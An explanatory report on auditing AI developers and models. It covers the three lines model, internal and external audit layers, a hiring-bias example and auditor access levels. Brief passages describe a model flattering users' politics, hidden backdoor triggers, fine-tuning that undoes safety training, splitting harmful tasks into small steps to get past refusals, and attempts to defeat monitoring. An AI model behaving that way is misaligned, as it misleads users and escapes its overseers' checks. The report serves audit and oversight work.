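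Internal audit should also make risk management more effective by finding practices that seem adequate but don't work. For example, a team might rely on a single list of possible harms, or fail to expect that somebody will deliberately get around a safeguard. The people who run a test may not notice what it misses, so internal audit can still help developers who say they already test their most capable models extensively. Developers can also say that some of their staff do much the same work as internal auditors, but those staff are in a weak position to point out gaps if they review tests as a side task and report to the managers responsible for them.

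The third benefit is that an internal auditor who reports directly to the board gives it another source of information. Non-executive directors work part-time and otherwise learn about the company mostly from the executives they oversee. Directors can act on what they learn by replacing the chief executive, blocking a partnership or changing how the company manages risk. External auditors could inform the board too, but they may lack context, the company may not want to show them unreleased research, and they usually see the company at only one point in time. They are therefore better as an addition to internal audit than as a replacement.

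This last argument seems the strongest because it holds even if internal auditors are no better than engineers at spotting technical faults. But it depends on a board that wants to hear bad news and has the power to act on it. Gomez and colleagues report Schuett's concern that independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

### Evidence that the model works

The model is widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, Huibers found that 75% of those who had heard of the model worked for organisations that followed it. Bantleon and colleagues surveyed 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in 2021, and 88% had implemented it. Among financial institutions the figure was 96%.

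There is much less evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. By 2023 nobody seemed to have published a high-quality study on this. Researchers cannot easily assign companies at random to have three lines or not, and companies implement the model so differently that comparing them is difficult. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark found that those that followed first- and second-line practices more closely had better financial results, but a company can make money while exposing other people to serious risks.

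The evidence for internal audit is somewhat stronger. Carcello and colleagues compared audited and unaudited units within the same companies, using a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk, but perceived risk would also fall if the audit had merely reassured them. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud. These findings may not carry over to AI developers, which do more research than the companies studied and whose products can cause a wider range of harm.

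### False security, blurred lines and extra lines

Several critics think the model can make people careless. Davies and Zhivitskaya express this objection with the saying that when several people are in charge, nobody really is. The lender's manager might take less care because the risk officer will check the figures, and the risk officer might take less care because the auditor will. If three independent checks each miss 1 fault in 10, only 1 fault in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if each group relaxes until it misses half, 125 in 1,000 get through, more than the 100 that one careful check would miss on its own. An internal auditor could test for this problem by checking whether each line would have caught a fault without the others.

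The lines can also blur. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated British banks, concluded in 2013 that this was part of why the model had failed. The Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit* recounts that staff who brought in revenue had more status than those who checked them. The commission recommended keeping the three lines separate and making particular non-executive directors personally responsible. The IIA's 2020 version of the model moved in the other direction by letting one person hold both first- and second-line roles. That may be unavoidable at a small company, but a researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and also decides how hard to test those refusals is checking their own work.

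Even companies that want separate lines have trouble drawing them. A Risk.net article, *The three lines of defence*, notes that everybody knows where to put a bond trader or an internal auditor, but that information security and the risk specialists within a business unit are harder to place. People interviewed for Enterprise Risk (2020), the magazine of the Institute of Risk Management, called interpretations of the model "fluid" and "messy" and said that the second line knows less than the first. This knowledge gap could well be worse at an AI developer, where few people outside the team that trained a model know its details and a risk officer may see only what that team chooses to show.

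*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) makes related criticisms. The first line often earns more by taking risks than by reducing them. The second line is often too close to the people making the profits, and lacks the skills to challenge them. The quality of internal audit depends on the individual auditors.

Another objection is cost. Another Risk.net article, also called *The three lines of defence*, reports that putting risk controllers into the first line has been expensive for banks and has made that line top-heavy. HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander revised their frameworks, and many banks added intermediate lines or assigned people by activity instead of department. At an AI developer, three groups might ask the same engineers for the same logs. The IIA wants the lines to coordinate to avoid gaps and unnecessary duplication. Some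 duplication is probably worthwhile where a mistake could be catastrophic.

Defenders of the three lines model usually blame companies for its failures. In *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, Daisley, McGuire and colleagues at the consultancy Oliver Wyman argue that the model's foundations are sound and that half-hearted adoption produces poor results. They may be right, but a defender can attribute any failure to poor implementation, which makes the model almost impossible to refute. The FMSB, a standards body for financial markets, is less certain where the fault lies. Its *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) reports that problems kept occurring despite firms' efforts, so people periodically saw the model as badly designed, badly implemented or both.

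Other critics would add lines. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth for banks and insurers, made up of regulators and external auditors who work closely with internal audit. The RENFORCE Blog (2016), from Utrecht University, supports the idea and would make these outsiders an inherent part of the internal system of controls, which would help them share information. But a regulator who is part of a company's controls may find it awkward to report that those controls have failed.

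The "five lines of assurance" model, which Leech and Hanlon described in 2016, gives more prominence to the board and chief executive. Treliant, a consultancy, likewise calls executive management and the board the fourth and fifth lines. A "fourth line" can mean a regulator in one scheme and the chief executive in another. Davies and Zhivitskaya think more lines would overcomplicate the model and neither firms nor regulators want to restructure it. The IIA accepts that the board is logically a line too, but left it unnumbered to avoid confusion. The number of lines probably matters less than whether the board reads the reports and acts on them.

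### Auditing one product before release

The three lines model sets out who should check an AI system, but very little about how to do it. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed a procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* because outsiders tend to audit a system after its release, when it may already have harmed people. In their procedure, a dedicated team of employees audits the system during development and compares it with the company's own ethical principles.

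They illustrate the five stages with an invented consulting firm that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse.

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could affect and which principles apply. They do little work on the system itself. A review board whose members have a range of backgrounds considers the ethics of the project, and the auditors write an assessment of its likely social impact. The main risk from the photo booth seems to be annoying a customer, while a mistake by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

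In the next stage, mapping, the auditors list everyone involved, interview the people building the system, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for working through how a design could fail and what each failure would cause. The screening tool could flag too many families, which would overwhelm staff and might separate children from parents who could have recovered, or it could flag too few and miss children in danger. A less obvious problem is that the photo booth may not work for autistic people or for people from cultures with different habits of smiling.

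The third stage is artifact collection, in which the auditors gather the documents that the developers should have produced. These include a model card, which describes how a model performs and what it is for, and a datasheet, which describes the data. In the example, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the booth's training data belong to people aged 45 or under. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or require the team to do so.

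During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have predicted. They might show the booth pictures chosen to confuse it and give the screening tool a varied set of family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low according to how likely and how severe the failure is. The booth performs worse for some under-represented groups, which conflicts with the firm's principle of non-discrimination.

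In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The booth's developers might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on. The firm might delay or cancel the screening tool. A final report and a file of all the documents let someone else reconstruct the decisions later.

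The procedure is thorough and can identify problems that an accuracy figure would hide. But both projects are hypothetical, so they show how an audit would proceed, not whether it would prevent harm. The procedure also lacks a rule like the lender's. Raji and colleagues ask how nearly equal a system's performance must be across groups to be acceptable, and say the field still needs standards for this. Without a threshold, a manager who wants to launch can accept every finding and still argue that the remaining difference is small.

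The team also does not have to be a third line. Raji and colleagues expect it to present its findings to leadership and the product teams, but do not require it to report to the board. An audit by employees is therefore not always "internal audit" in the IIA's sense.

### Auditing a frontier developer

Gomez and colleagues consider what internal auditors should examine at a company whose models could help somebody build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. They propose audits at three levels. These differ from the levels in the three-layered audit approach, which includes the products other companies build on a model.

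| Audit level | What auditors examine | How fast assurance goes stale | Cost | How much it slows deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether safeguards block harmful output | High | High | High |
| System | Access controls, protection of weights, monitoring and incident response | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides on release, what the board knows, and whether the company follows its safety policy | Low | Low | Low |
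| All three together | The whole chain | Low | High | Medium |

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but their results go out of date quickly because users keep finding new ways around safeguards. The audits require scarce specialists and may delay a release. But many developers already have outsiders test their models before launch, so the added burden may be smaller than the table indicates. Model-level audits also don't protect against theft of the weights.

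System-level audits can draw on decades of experience in auditing computer security, and the controls they examine change more slowly than models. An auditor can establish whether the company would notice a user getting around a safeguard, but not how often users do so. Governance-level audits are cheaper still because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but they can mislead. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and incident procedures, yet it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

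These ratings are the judgements of Gomez and colleagues, not measurements, and two of them look optimistic. Governance may be less stable than rated at a company that grows very quickly. They mention that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and warn that such changes can alter a company's risks well before the next audit. The low rating for all three levels together is also doubtful. Good monitoring may make up for a safeguard that has stopped working, but it does not update an old test of a model's capabilities.

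Audits are therefore difficult to time. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days, so three new models could appear between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance and stable controls, and more frequent ones for the areas that change fastest, especially after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability. A focused review of an urgent problem might take six to eight weeks. Software could check some controls continuously, although somebody would then have to audit the software. Each extra audit also takes time from the engineers and safety staff who have to answer questions.

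Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing internal audit. An in-house team knows the company and keeps its secrets inside, but outsiders may think it is "marking one's own homework". Outsourcing everything looks more independent and is quick to set up, but requires the company to share the most sensitive information. They favour a mixture, in which the company employs a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Arrangements can also change as a company grows. Monzo, a British bank, went from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 to a largely in-house team by 2024.

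### What an insider can see and say

An internal auditor's main advantage is access. Raji and colleagues point out that an outsider can often only send inputs to a finished system and see the outputs. The company usually treats the training data and earlier versions of the model as trade secrets. An insider can examine both, interview the people who made the decisions, and raise a problem while there is still time to change the design. At the lender, an outsider might discover that the system misjudges young borrowers more often, while an insider could identify the meeting where the team decided not to collect more data on them.

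Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to be in charge. Procedural information describes how the controls should work. Operational information, including interviews and incident records, shows what people really do. Technical information includes logs, test results and model weights. An auditor can use the first two kinds to judge whether a control is well designed, but needs operational evidence to find out whether staff follow it. In the Boeing 737 MAX case, the company had documented its procedures, but audits of its operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

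Insiders may not see everything. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could do enormous damage, so a company has good reason to limit access to the weights, even for its auditors. It can give auditors access for a short time, in a secure room, or while recording everything they do. If it still refuses, Gomez and colleagues say the auditor should give only limited assurance and explain what was missing. Outsiders sometimes get deep access too. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, temporary access to the internal reasoning of two models.

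Internal auditors are at a disadvantage because the company pays their salaries and controls who hears their findings. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and warn that audits can become a way to manage its reputation. The IIA's rules offer some protection by letting auditors tell the board privately what a manager would prefer to hide. But the 2020 model describes no way to report findings beyond the board. If the lender's directors hear that the system misjudges 9% of young borrowers and decide to keep using it, the auditor may not be allowed to tell a regulator, let alone the borrowers.

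The auditor is in an even more awkward position when the board itself is at fault. A governance-level audit should establish whether directors receive accurate information about dangerous capabilities and act on it. If they don't, the chief audit executive has to report this to the same directors, who set the audit budget and can dismiss the executive. Outside specialists can report it more freely, but under the arrangement Gomez and colleagues prefer, they may see only the evidence the internal team passes on.

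## Should an external audit examine the company, the model or the product?

When a lender builds its own AI system, an external auditor can ask one company for the loan records, the test results and the name of the manager in charge. But many firms now build products on a large language model (LLM) that another company trained. An auditor who examines one of these products may never meet the people who trained the model. If the audit covers the model instead, the auditor may not know what it will be used for.

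In the three-layered audit approach, proposed in 2023, auditors examine the provider, the model and the product separately. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) credits the idea to the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues.

### Why earlier audit procedures fell short

Before general-purpose models, AI auditors mostly examined systems built for one task, such as sorting job applications or reading medical scans. They could ask whether the task was legitimate and whether the system did it properly, or measure the system's effects on people. Neither method works well on a language model by itself. The model has no single purpose to judge, and its provider releases it before knowing most of its uses. Its skill at a particular task can also be hard to predict, even when its general performance is predictable.

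The design is based on seven claims about what an audit of a language model needs. Checking compliance is not enough, because in 2023 there were few standards to comply with, so auditors also have to ask open-ended questions about risk. The auditors must come from outside, since managers under competitive pressure may ignore unwelcome findings from their own staff. They still need the provider's active help, because it has the information and much of the expertise. They have to examine both the organisation and its technology, and the usual ways of testing technology need major changes to suit a model with no fixed purpose. They must test the model itself so that other developers can be told about its limits. Monitoring has to continue after release, because earlier tests cannot cover every use.

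The need for the provider's help can conflict with the need for auditors to be outsiders. An auditor who helps to shape a model's safeguards may later find it hard to criticise them, and the proposers accept that people could reasonably question whether such audits are independent.

### Governance, model and application audits

| Audit | What auditors examine | When | Access they need | What they produce |
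|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's management, lines of responsibility and quality controls | Before other firms adapt the model | Staff, internal documents and training data | A full report for the provider's directors, with selected findings for regulators and downstream developers |
| Model | The model's abilities and limits, and its training data | After initial training, before release | The model's parameters and training data | A report on its limits, for use in redesign, licences and product development |
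| Application | The product's purpose, legality and effects on people | Before launch and continuously afterwards | Inputs and outputs, plus public documents | Published findings, at least in summary, and logs of the product's effects |

Governance auditors check whether the provider's controls can catch the risks of language models, record how the provider developed the model, and establish who is responsible if it fails. They need deeper access than model or product auditors, partly to examine safeguards around risky projects that the provider would prefer not to discuss in public.

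Model auditors might test how well the model performs a range of tasks, how it handles unexpected inputs, how easily somebody could extract private training data from it, and how often it gives false information. These are only examples, chosen because they relate to known risks, carry over predictably into products, and can be measured with existing tools.

In an application audit, auditors first check whether the product's purpose is lawful and falls within the uses that the model's provider intended. They then measure how the product affects people, regardless of its purpose. Under the proposal, every provider would have to undergo governance and model audits, but application audits would be used more selectively.

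### Auditing a recruitment tool

Suppose a provider sells access to its model to a firm that builds a recruitment tool. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff, and they describe how such a tool works in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. It extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form that software can compare, scores each applicant and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The audit results that follow are invented.

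The governance auditors find that the provider tests every model before release and has put an executive in charge of risk. But complaints from business customers go to the sales department, and nobody there has to pass them on to the engineers. The auditors cannot tell whether the recruitment tool is fair, because it does not exist yet.

The model auditors submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name, and find no difference in how often the model recommends an interview. But they warn in their report that the model's scores are less reliable for applicants whose universities rarely appear in its training data. How much this matters depends on how an employer uses the scores, which the model auditors cannot know.

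The application auditors examine the finished tool at one employer. Because they have read the warning, they compare applicants who have foreign degrees with everyone else. The average score is the same, but the tool gives more of the foreign graduates a middling score:

| Score | Applicants with foreign degrees | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8% | 20% |
| Middle | 84% | 60% |
| Low | 8% | 20% |

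An employer that rejected only the low scorers would shortlist 92% of the foreign graduates and 80% of the others. This employer shortlists only the high scorers, so it selects 8% of the foreign graduates and 20% of the others. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. This employer's rate for foreign graduates is 40% of its rate for the others.

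Without the model auditors' warning, the application auditors might have compared only men with women and missed the problem. They should now report their own findings to the provider, which could retrain the model or at least add the problem to its documentation. But the sales department may not pass the findings on, so the governance auditors need to check on their next visit whether the provider has changed how it handles complaints.

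The application auditors also miss things. If they see only inputs and outputs, they may be unable to tell whether the tool lost the foreign degree when it read the CV or the model undervalued it. And they cannot tell whether other products built on the same model have the same fault.

A model audit that uses only simple tests may miss bias that appears when the model is used in a product. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models instructed not to discriminate showed little bias in simple hiring tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

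Karvonen and Marks brought the gap below 2.5% in every case by editing how the models represent race and gender internally. A recruitment firm that only rents access to a model could not make such edits. Application auditors are then the most likely to find the bias, but the model's provider is best placed to remove it.

A finding about a model can also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of job applications each. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Models released from 2024 onwards either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants by up to 3.01 points. A recruitment firm that relied on the 2023 result when it moved to a newer model could have corrected for a bias that the newer model did not have.

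Some faults have little to do with the model. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited providers of recruitment AI and made almost 300 recommendations, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The problems included filters based on protected characteristics, guesses about applicants' ethnicity or gender, and indefinite storage of personal data. Testing a language model before release would not have revealed how these companies filtered applicants or how long they kept personal data.

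### What the three audits leave open

The proposers concede that auditors may not be able to measure what they care about. TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, has 817 questions on 38 subjects, but a model could do well on it and still be unreliable in a specialised field. Concepts such as fairness also have competing definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once.

The proposal also leaves open who should carry out the audits and how to ensure that anyone acts on them. Under it, a firm should redesign or withdraw a product whose effects are unacceptable, but no one has the power to order this. If the employer in the example ignored the 8% figure, the application auditors could do little more than publish it.

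Technical audits also can't detect some harms. A language model that puts translators out of work, for example, may be working exactly as its maker intended. Deliberate misuse is difficult to audit for because an attacker needs only one weakness, while defenders have to find them all.

The proposers considered auditing the governance of downstream firms too, but thought this impractical because there are so many of them. In the example, therefore, no auditor has to ask who at the employer chose such a strict cut-off, or whether that person knew its effect. Each kind of audit has precedents, but the proposers argue for the benefit of linking all three without having tested them together.

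Pinacho-Davidson doubts that outsiders can do much at the upper two layers. Few rules can force a provider to open its management to a thorough audit, and a firm that rents a model usually cannot demand one. Pinacho-Davidson would therefore concentrate on the application, following the cybersecurity principle of "zero trust", treating no component as safe until somebody has verified it. Testers would first probe the model from outside for dangerous behaviour, then test the application using what they know about its users, rules and setting.

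This is realistic advice for a small recruitment firm, which has to work with the access it can get. As a general policy it would be wasteful, because a hundred firms might each have to find the same fault in the same model. It would also reveal little about faults that never show in a product, such as poor protection of the model against theft. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) takes a middle position. Providers cannot remove every bias in advance, because bias depends partly on context, but they can report links between a model's behaviour and particular groups. In the example, such a warning showed the application auditors where to look.

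### When findings about parts mislead

An accurate audit of one model can still give a false impression of the company that made it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about a whole system or company drawn from examining only a part or simplified version of it. They focus on frontier developers, defined as companies whose general-purpose AI is at most a year behind the best available, and describe four ways auditors can make the error.

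Auditors may examine a company's best-behaved model and never see the others. A frontier developer has many model versions at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If the provider in the recruitment example also gives its own engineers a more capable model without the usual safeguards, a clean report on the public model doesn't cover the risk from the internal one.

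A system can also change while the model inside it stays the same. After an audit, the company might loosen a filter, connect the model to a search engine, or send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Even without later changes, an audit's findings may not apply to the system customers use if the auditors tested a trial version with different settings.

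Parts that are safe on their own may be unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but contribute to the same harm when other software has it carry out a long series of smaller steps. Examining the model alone can also overstate risk, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee tells it that they feel overwhelmed. The software retrieves their recent messages about deadlines, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on that classification. The employee ends up the subject of a formal report because of a moment of stress. Someone who tested only the language model would have no reason to expect this, and someone who tested the whole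 chatbot might notice the unnecessary report but not know which part had caused it. Publishing the model's weights would not solve the problem, because the other parts would remain hidden.

The fourth error concerns security. A provider may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but store the model's weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without those safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have lost research secrets to theft. Neither an audit of the recruitment tool nor a test of the model's answers would reveal this weakness.

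These examples show that abstraction errors can happen, but Brundage and colleagues do not estimate how often. Some contributors also work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if companies adopted the proposal. Even if these errors are rare, a finding about one model cannot support a conclusion about a company unless the auditor knows what else the company has.

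### Three lenses on one company

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the main thing to assess, even when a particular audit covers only part of it. A lead auditor would combine evidence from three "lenses":

- Models and systems, which includes unreleased and customised versions as well as filters, system instructions and security controls.
- Computing hardware, meaning how much the company has, how well it protects it, and what it uses it for.
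- Governance, which covers decisions about development and release, responsibilities, responses to incidents, and whether staff take safety seriously in practice.

The lenses are useful mainly because auditors can check one against another. Suppose the provider reports two large training runs, but they account for only 70% of the computing time in its hardware records. An auditor who had only the provider's list of models would miss this gap. The other 30% could be poor record-keeping or an unreported model, and interviews about who approves training runs might settle which it is.

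Evidence about governance also helps auditors judge the other evidence. A safety report deserves less trust if its writer's bonus depended on an early launch. Brundage and colleagues would like researchers to develop a standard way to combine all the evidence into one structured argument about a company's safety. Until then, two auditors could weigh the same evidence quite differently. The group's AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit supports, are a first step toward such a standard.

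The proposal would leave the three-layered approach in place and mainly strengthen its governance layer. Under the 2023 approach, governance auditors would already have deep access and look at risky projects, but they would mostly assess procedures. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare those procedures with the systems and hardware they are supposed to control. The proposal would also close a gap in the timing of model audits. The 2023 approach schedules them before release, so a model that the company only uses internally might never get one.

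Auditors would run the same tests at the model layer, but would have to say how far the results apply to the company's other models and to later settings. The application layer would hardly change. Brundage and colleagues do not discuss audits of companies that merely use or integrate somebody else's model, so the recruitment firm is outside their scheme. They cite earlier layered approaches among the work they build on, and expect deployment-level assessments to remain necessary. Even a thorough audit of the provider would not show that one employer shortlists 8% of foreign graduates and 20% of everyone else.

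Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model it relies on. This seems right when the downstream audit finds no problem, because the auditors may have missed a fault that only the model's provider could see. It is less convincing when the audit does find a problem, because the gap between 8% and 20% is real whether or not anybody has audited the provider.

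Their scheme is also narrower than the 2023 approach because it concentrates on frontier developers that keep their models' weights private. The recruitment firm might use a small model whose weights anyone can download. The three-layered approach would still apply, although the governance auditors might struggle to find anyone to answer their questions.

### Who holds the evidence?

Even if everyone agrees on what to audit, the evidence may be spread across several companies. The model's provider has some of it, and those who deploy the model have the rest. In the recruitment example, the deployers' share is divided between the firm that builds the tool and the employer that uses it.

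| Party | What it has | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training data, test results, dates of updates | How employers use the scores and who gets hired |
| Recruitment firm | The software that reads CVs, instructions to the model, scoring rules | The model's training data and the employer's full hiring records |
| Employer | Applications, the cut-off, hiring decisions | How the model and the tool produce a score |

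Sharma and Molamohammadi describe how this division can weaken accountability. Testing each part separately may not reveal the bias. If an auditor does find it, it may be impossible to trace its cause, and the party legally required to fix it may not control the part that needs fixing. Meanwhile, each company can sincerely say that its own part complies with the rules. The analysis draws on published research and three sets of regulations. It explains how accountability can fail but does not measure how often it does.

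One auditor could examine the whole system if the provider, the recruitment firm and the employer all shared their evidence. Sharma and Molamohammadi claim that no single party could see enough to do this even if everyone cooperated, yet they also recommend audits of the complete system. A more likely obstacle is that some of these parties have no duty to share their evidence. New York City's hiring law, for instance, puts every obligation on the employer and lets the tool's vendor decline to take part.

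A lawsuit in the United States shows how this division works. Job applicants are suing Workday, which sells human resources software, alleging that its AI tools reject people because of their age, race, sex or disability. A federal judge refused to dismiss the claims, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the applicants may sue Workday over what its own AI does, but not over screening criteria that an employer chose. The court also refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers and are stored in accounts that Workday is not free to open. As of November 2026, the court had not decided whether the tools discriminate.

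An auditor hired by a vendor could run into the same barrier and be unable to find out which applicants the employers rejected. The distinction between the vendor's AI and the employer's settings is also hard to apply to the hypothetical recruitment tool. The model gives foreign graduates too many middling scores, which does little harm until the employer rejects everyone with a middling score, so the gap results from the model and the employer's rule together.

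European law requires firms to pass some of the evidence along the chain. Under the EU's AI Act, Punzi and colleagues explain, a firm that builds a high-risk recruitment tool must ensure that the tool complies, even if it relies on somebody else's model. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) notes that the model's provider must publish a summary of its training content, and that firms further down the chain can largely rely on the provider's documents, backed by a written agreement. If a firm changes an AI system's purpose and thereby makes it high-risk, the firm takes on the provider's duties and the original provider must cooperate, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). These duties help, but the recruitment firm probably could not learn from a summary of the training content how well the model interprets foreign degrees.

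Better records would make it easier to combine the evidence. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) designed software that logs changes to a model alongside the approvals for them. The log makes tampering evident and can extend across several organisations. Sharma and Molamohammadi propose that employers and vendors record which version of a tool made each decision, which cut-off applied, when the vendor updated the tool, and when a recruiter overruled it. With such records, an auditor could check whether the gap for foreign graduates appeared after an update or after the employer raised its cut-off.

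The companies also need to agree in advance what happens when an auditor finds a problem. Sharma and Molamohammadi suggest contracts that specify who must fix each kind of fault, how quickly and at whose expense. They want employers to set a threshold for suspending a tool and to have people ready to screen applications by hand. In the example, the employer could lower its cut-off or stop using the tool the same day, while retraining the model might take the provider months.

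## How much confidence can an external audit give?

Suppose two auditors each report finding no evidence that a company's model could help somebody carry out a major cyberattack. One spent three weeks sending requests to the model, while the other spent three years going through the company's records and examining the model from the inside. Even if both are honest, a regulator should rely much more on the longer audit. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences in confidence explicit. Much of the difference comes from what the company lets its auditors see.

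### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor see everything inside the model and fine-tune it (train it further). "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and released the system, including code, training data and the company's own test results.

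As far as was publicly known when Casper and colleagues wrote, external auditors of the leading private models had mostly black-box access. Its main weakness is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they cannot prove that a model has no faults beyond the ones they find.

If an auditor sends 10,000 requests and gets no dangerous answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model handles 100 million requests a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, which an attacker's won't. A model might even have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular phrase that ordinary requests would almost never contain.

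White-box access makes the search for faults more efficient because an auditor can calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards a forbidden answer. These requests often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that safety training hid but did not remove. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This matters if the model could be stolen, because a thief could do the same.

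An auditor with white-box access may also find some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only compare its answers to conservative and liberal users. A white-box auditor can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program can't predict them, the model probably isn't using that information. These methods are imperfect, and a better program might succeed where this one failed.

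*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works with any system design, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, since the minimum may not be enough, but it leaves open when auditors need more.

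Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose an answer with three access levels:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
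- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for example when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

These names are easy to confuse with the AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. An access level describes what an evaluator receives to test one model.

Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a separate part of access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even white-box access would be of limited use in a week, because evaluators need time to design tests, fix mistakes in them and run them again. Charnock and colleagues say more time can also benefit the developer by preventing false alarms.

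Auditors also need to talk to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors need access "to people, primarily".

### The four AI Assurance Levels

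The table sets out what auditors would see and do at each level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| Level | Duration | Access to AI systems | Access to the organisation | Main methods | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning and output probabilities | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, some red-teaming, document review | Achievable already |
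| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with the option of removing all safeguards; samples of logs and training data | Safety cases, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed records of computing use | Authority to examine any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Continuous automated monitoring, study of the models' inner workings, review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
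| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus logs that reveal any tampering | Several independent audit teams with full access; inspections at short notice | Checks on the hardware, rewards for whistleblowers, attempts to defeat the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Access labels are not entirely consistent. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as black-box, but it includes output probabilities, which Casper and colleagues class as grey-box.

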